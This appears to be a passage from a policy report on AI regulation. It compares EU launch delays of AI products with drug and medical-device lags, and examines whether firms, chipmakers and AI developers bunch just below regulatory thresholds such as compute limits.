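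The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers warned that enforcement could still create barriers (Figueiredo, 2026). One researcher, John Lidiard, wants policymakers to count delayed access as a drawback when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

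EU users once had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a general index of capabilities. Anthropic opened its web application for Claude 3 Opus to them 71 days after it did so for American users. In the earlier worked example with a six-month window, that delay would cost about 63% of what the EU users would have brought in. But European developers could use the same model through the API from the first day, so the delay depended on the product as well as the model.

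Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. Europeans did have trouble getting restricted models such as Mythos Preview, and in June the American export controls cut off their access to Fable. The GovAI researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

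### The laws behind the best-known cases

| Product | Law involved | What people in the EU went without | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard (2023) | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law | The whole chatbot | About four months after the first launch |
| Meta's multimodal Llama models (2024 and 2025) | Meta named none; probably the GDPR | A licence to run and build on the models | No end date in the licences |
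| Apple Intelligence (2024) | Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest platforms | The features on iPhones and iPads | About five months |
| Apple's Siri AI (2026) | DMA | The assistant on iPhones, iPads and watches | Until about March 2027 at the earliest |

Google launched Bard in March 2023. By June it was available in 180 countries, including the UK but not the EU (Brinkmann, 2023, *Google forced to delay Bard rollout in the EU again*). Google then told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it intended to launch in the EU that week. The commission replied publicly that it had received no detailed briefing and had not seen a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to people's data (quoted in Silicon Republic). Google postponed the launch until 13 July. By then it had given users more information and more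 control over their data (Akin Gump, 2023, *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard*).

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a pre-release review, because a regulator asked for documents before the launch and the company waited. But the request explains only the last month of the delay. Google had already left the EU out for three months, perhaps because it expected questions about privacy.

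The UK had similar privacy law, but people there were already using Bard when the British privacy regulator asked Google for Bard's impact assessments in a letter dated 15 June (ICO, 2023). The Irish regulator made the same request that week, before Bard had launched in its jurisdiction.

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which handles images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*. heise online's *Meta* noted that it was unclear whether the company meant the AI Act, the DMA or another law.

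Privacy law is the most likely reason Meta withheld its multimodal models from Europe. In June regulators had made Meta pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Fudzilla reported that the obstacle was the GDPR, not the AI Act. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* also links the decision to the risk of fines under privacy law. Meta's releases support this explanation. It offered Europeans the text-only Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, but withheld the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, the largest of which has 90 billion. A company trying to avoid the AI Act's compute threshold would have withheld Llama 3.1 and released Llama 3.2.

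Meta enforced the exclusion through its licence, which gives no rights to people domiciled in the EU or to companies with their main place of business there. They may still use someone else's product that contains the model. A French company therefore can't build an application on Llama 3.2's multimodal models, but its employees can use an American application built on them. Durner noticed in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Meta also blocked downloads from the EU on Hugging Face. Meta kept the same clause for Llama 4's multimodal models in 2025.

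Apple has withheld AI features from European iPhones twice because of the DMA, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*. The second and larger case began on 8 June 2026, when Apple announced its new assistant, Siri AI. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says EU regulators interpret the DMA as requiring the company to give rival assistants the same access to a user's messages, files and applications as soon as it launches its own. Apple proposed an intermediary program to control this access, which it would introduce over 18 months after launching Siri AI. The European Commission rejected the proposal.

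The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching new products, and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" (Newsday (2026)). He said the Commission refused an exemption because it would have denied iPhone users an equal chance to choose a rival assistant, according to AJC's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

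Apple offers Siri AI in the EU on Macs and its Vision headset but not on all of its devices, so concern about the safety of the underlying model can't be what keeps it off the others.

Apple may also be withholding the assistant to get the rule changed. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission, and that he thought in October it would last at least five more months. A developer facing a pre-release review could do the same. Its absence from a market would then make the review look more burdensome than it is, because the developer would be staying out partly to bargain.

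### The drug lag

The United States tightened its drug rules in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, caused thousands of birth defects. Companies now had to prove that a new drug worked, not just that it was safe, before the FDA would approve it. Britain had a lighter, voluntary system for most of the following decade.

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the new drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. He reported in 1973 that, of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many reached Britain first. Of the drugs that reached only one country, nearly four times as many were available in Britain. Wardell called the American delay the "drug lag".

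His comparison could not show how much patients lost. Donald Kennedy, then head of the FDA, argued in *A Calm Look at "Drug Lag"* (1978) that counting missing drugs does not measure their medical value. Countries also differ in much more than their drug laws, including how doctors prescribe and which companies are based there.

The order later reversed. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) examined drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Of the 190 approved in both the United States and Europe, about 64% were approved first in the United States. The FDA's median review took 322 days, compared with 366 at the European Medicines Agency. American law still required proof that a drug worked, but since 1992 the FDA had charged companies fees to pay for more reviewers and had worked to deadlines. A country can therefore become the first place companies launch while still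 requiring that evidence, if its reviewers work faster.

Approval is only one factor in where a drug goes on sale. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2005), in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, followed 85 drugs across 25 countries and found that only 55% of possible launches took place. Countries with lower expected prices got fewer drugs and got them later. Some governments base their prices on those in other countries, so a company that accepts a low price in Portugal may have to accept less in Germany too. *The EU Health Technology Assessment Regulation Halo Effect* describes staggering launches by commercial priority as normal practice in Europe.

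### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Medical devices offer a cleaner comparison, because for years the EU and US systems differed mainly in how much clinical evidence they required. In the EU, private organisations called notified bodies certify devices, and a manufacturer could often get a certificate by showing that its device was equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA usually wanted clinical trials for high-risk devices. Kearney and McDermott (2023), in *The Challenges for Manufacturers of the Increased Clinical Evaluation*, cite the EU's lighter data requirements as one reason manufacturers traditionally launched in Europe first.

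Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, examined 27 heart and blood-vessel devices that had recently received European approval. Only seven also had American authorisation, which came three to seven years after the European authorisation.

*Market of First Launch for High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Kadakia, Lalani and colleagues, 2024) covers a larger sample of 230 devices that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023. Manufacturers launched 184 of them (80%) outside the United States first. Where the dates were public, the median gap between foreign and American approval was 5.1 years.

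The FDA's review took a median of 0.96 years, less than a fifth of that gap, so a faster review would have removed only a small part of the delay. Manufacturers spent most of the rest on other things, probably including trials the FDA required and decisions about when to enter the American market. Devices that qualified for special treatment, such as priority review, got through the FDA faster but reached the American market even later, a median of 5.7 years after their first foreign approval.

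The sample leaves out every device that manufacturers sold in Europe but never brought to the United States, so the true preference for launching abroad may have been stronger than 80%.

### Why the first product of its kind waits longest

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compared the first high-risk device of each type with later ones, using FDA approvals from 1977 to 2007. The first devices spent 34% longer in review, a difference of about 7.2 months. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small companies were less likely to be first with a new type of device, which fits the idea that they can least afford the wait.

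*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains the two kinds of uncertainty that Stern separated. Regulators may not understand a new technology, or neither regulators nor companies may know what an application should contain. Her results pointed to the second, since review times had little to do with how novel the technology was but fell considerably once the FDA had published guidelines for that type of device.

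European AI launches seem to follow a similar pattern. Bard was one of the first chatbots of its kind, and the Irish regulator and Google had not agreed on what Google should submit. The GovAI researchers suggest that later delays became rarer partly because regulators had clarified how privacy law applies to language models. Another explanation they mention is that developers had built up legal departments and had more to gain from selling everywhere.

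### Did stricter European rules reverse the order?

In May 2021 the EU began applying its Medical Device Regulation, which requires more clinical evidence and makes it much harder for companies to rely on a new device's equivalence to an older one. If companies had been launching in Europe because its rules were lighter, some should have stopped doing so after the change.

Boston Consulting Group's *For Cutting-Edge Innovations, the US Pulls Ahead of the EU* describes a survey, conducted with a centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, of medical device executives responsible for 105 product registrations. According to MedTech Dive, 89% planned to put American authorisation first. But Medical Design Sourcing's *Has the CE mark lost its appeal for novel medical device developers?* notes that 90 of the 102 companies had their headquarters in the United States and only nine in the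 EU. American companies have reasons to start at home regardless of what Europe does.

Surveys with more European manufacturers found smaller effects in the same direction. In Kearney and McDermott's survey of 68 companies, about 42% of those with high-risk devices planned to launch outside the EU first. *Reforming medical device regulation in Europe* (Schönfelder, Melvin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 211 manufacturers in which launches of innovative products in the EU had fallen by 33% among large device makers and 19% among small ones.

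The larger fall among big companies is surprising if compliance costs are the main problem, because those costs burden small companies more. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* offers the explanation that small manufacturers may lack easy access to another regulator's process. A company needs staff, partners and money in another market before it can choose to launch there first.

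Medical software is the nearest parallel to AI models. *Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* surveyed 35 companies. Six of the 26 that had planned a launch had cancelled one because of the regulation. Six of the 35 had withdrawn, or were withdrawing, at least one product from the EU while still selling it elsewhere. The sample is small, and companies with complaints may have been more willing to respond.

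Medical device review is now faster in the United States than in Europe. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that European certification takes a median total of about 19 to 22 months, while the FDA's median review time in Kadakia and colleagues' sample was under 12 months. The two figures cover different mixes of devices, so the real difference might be smaller.

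Launch records provide less clear evidence than the surveys. In Kadakia and colleagues' data, the number of devices launched first in the United States rose from two in 2013 to 12 in 2023. This trend began well before 2021, so the European regulation can't explain all of it. The FDA had also been speeding up its own process. Devices typically reached the United States about five years after their first foreign approval, so many that the FDA approved in 2023 had gone on sale abroad around 2018, under the old European rules. American approvals would therefore show a full reversal only towards the end of the 2020s.

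The regulation has therefore probably reversed the order in which many manufacturers, especially large ones, plan to enter markets, but nobody has yet shown the same reversal in actual launches. Most of the surveys also come from companies that would like lighter rules. Better evidence should arrive from January 2028, when notified bodies must publish how long their certifications take.

### What later markets gain by waiting

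Patients in a country that gets a device late can benefit from earlier users' experience with it. Kadakia and colleagues' sample included 184 devices that launched abroad first. Manufacturers had withdrawn eight of these from a foreign market before the FDA approved them, and American doctors and regulators knew about those withdrawals before American patients received the devices.

Researchers from Harvard and King's College London compared 309 medical devices approved in both the EU and the US, 63% of them in the EU first. The devices approved first in the EU were three times as likely to need safety alerts or recalls as those approved first in the US, according to PlasticsToday's *Gone Are the Days of Europe-First Medical Device Innovation*. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* also finds a higher risk for devices approved first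 in the EU. Manufacturers may have taken their less proven products to Europe first because they could not yet satisfy the FDA, which could explain part of the difference.

Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, weighed this benefit against the drawbacks of waiting. They studied coronary stents, the small mesh tubes that hold heart arteries open, using purchasing data from European and American hospitals. European hospitals could choose from more stents and got them sooner, but their use of a new stent fluctuated at first and settled as doctors learned how good it was. American hospitals had trial results from the start, and their use was steadier.

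Grennan and Town then built a model of the market to estimate what would happen if regulators required more or less testing. More testing gives doctors better information, but it delays good products and discourages some companies from entering. They found that the American requirements were close to the best balance for stents and the European ones were too light, so by their measure much of the American delay was worthwhile.

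### What carries over to AI models

The medical evidence makes it plausible that a strict review in one region would change where AI developers launch first. The delays should be much shorter for AI, though, because a developer can send the same test results to Brussels, Sacramento and Washington within days, while a medical device manufacturer may need years of trials to satisfy a second regulator. Only tests that one regulator requires and the others don't would add much time.

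AI models also go out of date faster than drugs or devices. A patent can protect a drug or device for years after a late launch, but a model that reached Europe 5.1 years late would be several generations behind. A long review is therefore more likely to keep a model out of a market altogether.

AI products also differ from medical devices in how they reach new countries. A device manufacturer has to find distributors and train surgeons before it can sell in a new country, so staying out is the default. An AI company can serve most of the world from its existing data centres and has to act to keep a region out, for example by blocking its users or writing an exclusion into a licence. It can also end the exclusion in a day, so it loses less by withholding a product as a bargaining tactic.

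A late European launch of an AI product is easier to attribute to regulation than a late drug launch in Portugal, because governments don't usually set the price of a chatbot subscription. It is still hard to tell which regulation caused the delay, since a single EU launch may have to comply with the GDPR, the DMA and the AI Act.

Waiting for a later launch has only some of the benefits for AI models that it has for medical devices. Millions of people can try a new model in its first week, so a region that gets it a month later might already know about most of its common faults, such as false answers or leaks of personal data. But a stent can harm only the patient who receives it, while someone in Ohio can use a model to attack a hospital in Lyon whether or not the developer sells it in France. A late European launch would not protect the hospital from that attack, and it might leave the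 hospital's security staff without the model they need to find the weakness first.

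## What do firms in other industries do at a regulatory threshold?

Firms often stay just below a regulatory threshold when doing so costs them little. Most firms that respond were already close to the threshold, so it usually changes the size of a few firms slightly. The American rule that companies must report large mergers in advance, which is the closest parallel to a pre-release review, seems to have had a bigger effect. After Congress exempted mid-sized deals in 2001, competitors bought each other roughly a fifth more often than they otherwise would have.

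### Measuring bunching

To measure bunching, economists count the firms at each size and fit a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the sizes nearest the threshold. The curve estimates how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. If some firms are avoiding the rule, there will be more firms than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above it.

This method can mislead if the distribution wouldn't be smooth even without the rule, for example because people like round numbers. To test whether the rule is responsible, researchers also check whether the excess appears when the rule takes effect, moves when the threshold moves, and is absent among exempt firms.

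Researchers also try to separate real changes from changes in reporting. A company that decides not to hire a fiftieth employee and one that has 50 employees but reports 49 look the same in the data, but only the first has changed its business.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that reached 50 employees had to set up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also needed a profit-sharing plan, and large layoffs became more expensive.

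*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Its main estimates are for manufacturers in 2000. The number of firms drops sharply at the regulatory threshold of 50 employees and stays unusually low up to about 58. Away from the threshold, the number of firms with *n* employees is roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−1.8</sup>, which would make firms with 50 employees only about 4% rarer than firms with 49.

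From this pattern, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, though the figure ranges from 0.7% to 5.9% depending on how quickly they assume returns diminish as a firm grows. A firm with 59 employees would pay about €14,000 a year, so a firm with 49 employees that expected to earn less than that by growing to 59 would do better not to grow.

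Much of the response seems to be real. Investment per worker rises sharply near the threshold, and employees of firms just below it work up to 3.6% more hours a year. These firms appear to use machines and overtime instead of hiring. They also tend to stay the same size. About 12% of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of firms with 47.

But some firms may have under-reported their staff. The drop at 50 employees is sharpest in the tax accounts, where firms report their own average headcount, and less clear in payroll records. Garicano and colleagues doubt that cheating explains much, partly because France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Some owners may have split their companies instead. The drop is less pronounced when subsidiaries with the same owner are counted as one firm, although independent firms also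 cluster just below 50.

Avoidance accounts for little of the rule's estimated cost. If wages adjust freely, the economy loses about 0.02% of GDP because firms are the wrong size, while complying costs about 1.3%. If wages adjust only partly, the total rises to about 3.4%, mainly because of unemployment.

### American companies worth less than $75 million

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires managers of listed companies to assess the companies' internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check that assessment. Compliance cost the average multibillion-dollar company about 0.5% of revenue, but small companies up to nearly 3%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a public float (the market value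 of shares that insiders don't hold) below $75 million.

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies deliberately stayed below the limit. An earlier draft of the paper compares companies under the limit with somewhat larger ones worth less than $150 million, both before the act and after the first postponement. After the postponement, the companies under the limit invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders.

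These companies also seem to have timed their news. The SEC measured public float on only one day a year, at the end of the second financial quarter. Gao and colleagues found that, in that quarter, companies under the limit disclosed more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to lower the share price. Delaying good news by a few weeks disrupts a company much less than cancelling a factory, so measuring on a single known date made the limit easier to avoid.

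A company that crossed the limit even briefly could remain subject to the duties after falling back below it. Until December 2005, it could leave the stricter category only if its float and its revenue both stayed below $25 million for two years in a row. This gave companies near the limit a reason to keep some distance below it.

The bunching was fairly modest: undetectable before the act, present mostly between 2003 and 2009, and almost gone between 2010 and 2015. The decline is surprising because Congress made the exemption from the auditor's check permanent in 2010, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016). One possible reason is that regulators simplified the audit standard in 2007, which made crossing the limit less expensive.

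### Cars at fuel-economy cut-offs

The American gas guzzler tax applies to passenger cars rated below 22.5 miles per gallon and rises in steps from $1,000 to $7,700 per car. A car rated at 22.4 is therefore taxed $1,000 and one rated at 22.5 is not taxed, although the second car uses only about 2.4 gallons less over 12,000 miles.

In *Car Notches*, James Sallee and Joel Slemrod (2012) examined the decimals of the ratings. If manufacturers ignored the tax, about as many ratings should fall just below each cut-off as just above it, but they found more just above. Ratings also bunched where rounding gives a vehicle a better whole number on the fuel-economy label that buyers see, so manufacturers respond to publicity as well as to taxes.

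Engineers can often make a real improvement of a tenth of a mile per gallon through small changes to the tyres, gearing or weight. The cut-offs therefore lead to some of the improvements the government wants, but they give the maker of a car rated at 22.0 little reason to improve it unless it can reach 22.5.

### Mergers that no longer needed notification

Until 1976, American companies could complete a merger before the government knew about it, and undoing one was slow. When El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019). Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies notify the government of large mergers and wait 10 to 30 days before completing them.

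Merger review resembles a pre-release review in timing and purpose. The government wants to look before a merger closes because a merger is hard to reverse, as is publishing a model's weights. But merger officials can go to court to block a deal, while Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to refuse a release.

In February 2001, an amendment raised the main threshold for reporting a merger to officials from about $15 million to $50 million. The rules on which mergers were illegal stayed the same. Officials could still investigate a smaller deal, but they had to find out about it themselves.

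Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to test how much notification had mattered. Because merger activity fell generally after the dot-com boom, he compared deals that the amendment had exempted with larger deals that still needed notification, rather than just counting mergers before and after 2001. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. Officials are most likely to oppose mergers between competitors, so companies should have been most eager to attempt those once they no longer had to notify officials.

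The online appendix to the study gives the yearly averages:

| Newly exempt deals | Average per year, 1994–2000 | Average per year, 2002–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | 1,732 | 5 |
| Investigations | 160 | 12 |
| Completed mergers of all kinds | 2,128 | 1,595 |

After some deals became exempt from notification, mergers between competitors increased relative to other mergers. The clearest version of the calculation in Wollmann's appendix (2018) excludes deals above $150 million. In that version, mergers between competitors rose by 293 a year relative to other mergers among newly exempt deals, and by 58 among deals that still needed notification. The difference is 235 extra mergers a year, an increase of about 21%. The full sample gives 324.

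Officials rarely blocked mergers even before the change. They stopped an average of 13 a year before 2001 and nine a year afterwards, out of thousands. The notification rule must therefore have worked mainly by discouraging companies from attempting certain deals, an effect that the number of blocked mergers doesn't measure.

Stapp accepts that the amendment increased merger activity but objects to calling the result harmful. Wollmann treated companies as competitors if they shared a four-digit industry code, and these codes are very broad. In 52 of 80 American price-fixing cases from the 1970s, the industry was at least 100 times the size of the market affected. Companies may also have bought more small rivals because doing so had become cheaper and quicker, or because they no longer feared that officials would mistakenly block a harmless deal.

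These objections matter more for merger policy than for whether review changes behaviour. Under any of Stapp's explanations, companies did deals after 2001 that the review would have discouraged.

Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis, *How to Get Away with Merger* (2020), addresses harm more directly. It covers more than 4,300 clinic acquisitions between 1996 and 2017, about half of them exempt from notification. An average clinic was worth only about $4 million, so a company could buy a chain of a dozen or more without notifying anyone. Patients need treatment several times a week and rarely travel far for it, so researchers can see which clinics compete. When a notified deal would have left a local market with one or two owners, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nearly always made the companies sell clinics, but it almost never did so when the deal was exempt.

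Patients were worse off after exempt deals that greatly reduced local competition. Wollmann's 2026 summary reports that yearly survival fell two percentage points, from 86%, and the share of patients hospitalized rose four points, from 64%. He estimates that reviewing every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government about $10 million. His estimate excludes the companies' costs.

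### Did buyers set prices just below the limit?

Researchers disagree about whether buyers also adjusted prices to avoid notification. Wollmann saw no bunching of dialysis deals just below the limit. He also thought a bunching test would work badly for mergers in general, because buyers and sellers like round prices and Congress had chosen a round limit. In his data, 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million, while only five to ten fell in each narrow price band on either side. Structuring a deal to escape notification is also illegal, and fines can exceed $42,000 a day.

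John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart examined American deals from 2001 to 2019 and found an unusual number just below the limit for premerger notification (*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). The excess moved each year when the FTC announced a new limit. They found no excess around the following year's limit or among hotel and real-estate deals, which are always exempt.

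These checks make it hard to attribute the result to round numbers. The two results may also be compatible, because the limit has changed every year since 2005 and is no longer a round number, so bunching is easier to detect.

The contracts suggest how buyers kept prices down. Deals just below the limit more often included earnouts, payments that depend on how the acquired business performs later, which give buyers more discretion over the value they assign to a deal. Buyers paid a smaller premium over the company's value, but more often kept its chief executive and extended insurance for its directors. Some of these terms change only the reported price, but Kepler, Naiker and Stewart also found that retail prices rose after such deals, so the mergers had real effects.

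Companies can also keep officials from noticing an exempt deal. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), Wollmann examined mergers whose price the companies never published, which made up 60% of the total. After 2001, these mergers became nearly 50% more common relative to deals with published prices, and a growing share were between competitors. His earlier study left them out, so it probably understated the effect. A rule can thus reduce the information researchers need to measure its effects.

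### Nvidia's chips for China

AI chip designers have worked to a published technical limit. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that were both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Large AI models need thousands of chips working together, so officials treated fast connections as a sign that a chip was suitable for training them.

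Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded within about a month. Its A800 was essentially the restricted A100 with the connection slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The company said publicly that the chip met the government's "clear test". In March 2023 it made the H800, a similar version of its newer H100.

| Chip | Limit it was designed around | The chip's value | How officials responded |
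|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | 600 gigabytes per second between chips | 400 | New limits on computing performance in October 2023 |
| H20 | Performance score of 2,400 | 2,368 | Licence requirement in April 2025 |

In October 2023, a new rule replaced the connection speed test with a performance score, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. It also limited performance relative to the chip's area. The new rule covered both of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market.

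Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 1.3% below the relevant limit. This required a much larger reduction in performance than slowing a connection, leaving the H20 with only about 15% of the H100's computing performance. But the rule did not cover memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models.

In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to enable AI in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." In practice, controls took longer. The first gap in the rules lasted about a year, and Nvidia's H20 chip remained exempt until April 2025, when the government told the company that it needed a licence to sell the H20 or other chips with similar memory or connection speeds. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.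 The government reversed its position that summer and agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

These are a few products from one company, too few to fit a smooth curve to, but their designs leave little doubt about Nvidia's motive. Although buyers did get slower chips, the changes didn't do enough to achieve the rule's purpose of holding back Chinese AI. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rule.

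### When avoidance is large

Firms avoid a threshold most when crossing it costs a lot and staying below it costs little. French firms also took on some extra duties at ten employees, but Garicano and colleagues estimate that these added almost nothing to the cost of each worker. Firms responded much more strongly to the threshold at 50 employees.

How easily a firm can stay below a threshold depends on what the rule measures. A company can postpone good news until after a measurement date, and a buyer and seller can move part of a price into an earnout. A dialysis company that wants to buy 30 clinics would find it harder to make the purchase look smaller. It could split the purchase into several deals, but only about a tenth of proposed clinic acquisitions were partial sales. Among these, about 20 sales of a single clinic from one large chain to another reduced local competition unusually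 sharply, so some companies may have been splitting purchases to avoid notification.

Firms also have to expect a threshold to last long enough to be worth planning around. The faster they can adjust a product, the less stable the threshold has to be. The merger limit changes every year, but the FTC announces it in advance, and a deal takes only months to arrange. Nvidia found it worthwhile to design a chip for a limit that lasted 18 months.

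Bunching can be small or absent even where a rule has size thresholds. Garicano and colleagues cite research on Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found thresholds had relatively little effect on the overall distribution of firm sizes, though firms just under them grew more slowly. Those countries may have too many different thresholds for any one to stand out, or may enforce them unevenly.

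Poor data can also hide bunching. In the French model, raising the typical error in measured firm size from about 15% to 50% makes the bunching almost impossible to see, although the firms' behavior is unchanged. Outsiders' estimates of an AI model's training compute can easily contain errors that large.

A threshold can also miss firms that never tried to avoid it. Some American merger rules depend on the book value of a company's assets, which leaves out most of the value of software or research developed in-house. *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital* (Kepler, McClure and Stewart, 2024) found that thousands of acquisitions went unreported for this reason. These companies had not made themselves smaller, so a bunching test would not detect them. The dialysis chains didn't bunch either, but their buyers escaped almost all enforcement.

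## Do AI developers stay outside review with smaller or unreleased models?

No public evidence shows that a developer has trained a smaller model, or kept a model unreleased, to avoid review. But developers could be doing either without outsiders noticing. Public data on training compute are too sparse and imprecise to show whether models cluster just below a review threshold, and companies publish very little about unreleased models. The cases from 2026 suggest that releasing a smaller model does little to avoid review when officials are concerned about hacking ability, and that leading developers now tend to divide their releases by risk instead of size.

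### Is there bunching below 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP?

The most useful public list comes from Epoch AI, whose researchers searched recent releases from companies with enough hardware, the top of benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. By mid-2025 they had found 33 models that developers had probably trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the EU's threshold. They gave a numerical estimate for 25 of them:

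| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 |
| Above 1.2 and below 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 3 |
| 2 to 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 |
| 5 to 10 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 4 |
| Above 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 |

Six models are at or just above the threshold, whereas a developer trying to avoid the EU's duties would stay below it. One of the six, Inflection-2.5, may belong below the threshold. Its developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which implies about 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but Epoch AI raised the figure to 10<sup>25</sup> because the model outperformed its predecessor.

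A bunching test also needs the number of models just below the threshold, but this list leaves out models below it. Epoch AI mentions another 22 models that are probably below 10<sup>25</sup> but might not be. Depending on their actual training compute, there could be a cluster just below the threshold or none at all.

Better estimates would help, but developers often don't publish the information that researchers need. Training compute is usually estimated by multiplying a model's parameter count by the number of tokens in its training data, and then by six. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. To stay at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with a model of that size, Meta would have had to stop at about 4.1 trillion tokens. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, but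 outsiders can do it only if they know the parameter and token counts.

Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision. It derived many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, two landed on the wrong side of the EU's threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, had used 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but the method gave 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An average error would make a model that used 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP appear to have used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> or 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Much smaller errors were enough to hide bunching in the French data on company size.

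There are also too few models near the threshold to detect avoidance reliably. Suppose 16 models fall close to it and, without a rule, eight would be on each side. If three developers each shrink a model to avoid the rule, 11 will be below and five above. Even with perfect data, chance alone would put 11 or more below the threshold about one time in ten.

The timing is also a problem because the duties attached to the EU threshold began to apply only in August 2025, about when the list ends. Developers had known about the threshold since 2024, but most of these companies planned their training runs when crossing it had no immediate consequences.

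There is even less data around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above it, and Opus 4 may actually be below it, since Epoch AI's range for that model is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The next largest estimate is 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, for GPT-4.5, so there is no group of models just under the threshold.

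Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. President Trump had rescinded Executive Order 14110, which used the same threshold, a month earlier. Training runs this large take months, so xAI probably planned Grok-3 while the order's reporting requirement still applied, yet the model went well past the threshold. But reporting is a small burden, and xAI's decision doesn't show what it would have done if it had faced a month's wait.

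Grok-3 also shows why the leading developers are unlikely to keep their models just below the EU's threshold. A company that stayed under 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in early 2025 would have trained with about 2% of the compute that xAI used. Staying under is more realistic for a mid-sized developer whose next model would only slightly exceed the threshold.

It may become possible to test for bunching as more models reach these sizes. Epoch AI's median projection is about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But the projection covers only announced models, and developers would still have to publish their training compute for bunching to be measured accurately.

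### Why training compute has become a weaker measure

Developers are tempted to stay below a compute threshold only if they can still sell a model trained with less compute. Selling such a model has become easier for three reasons.

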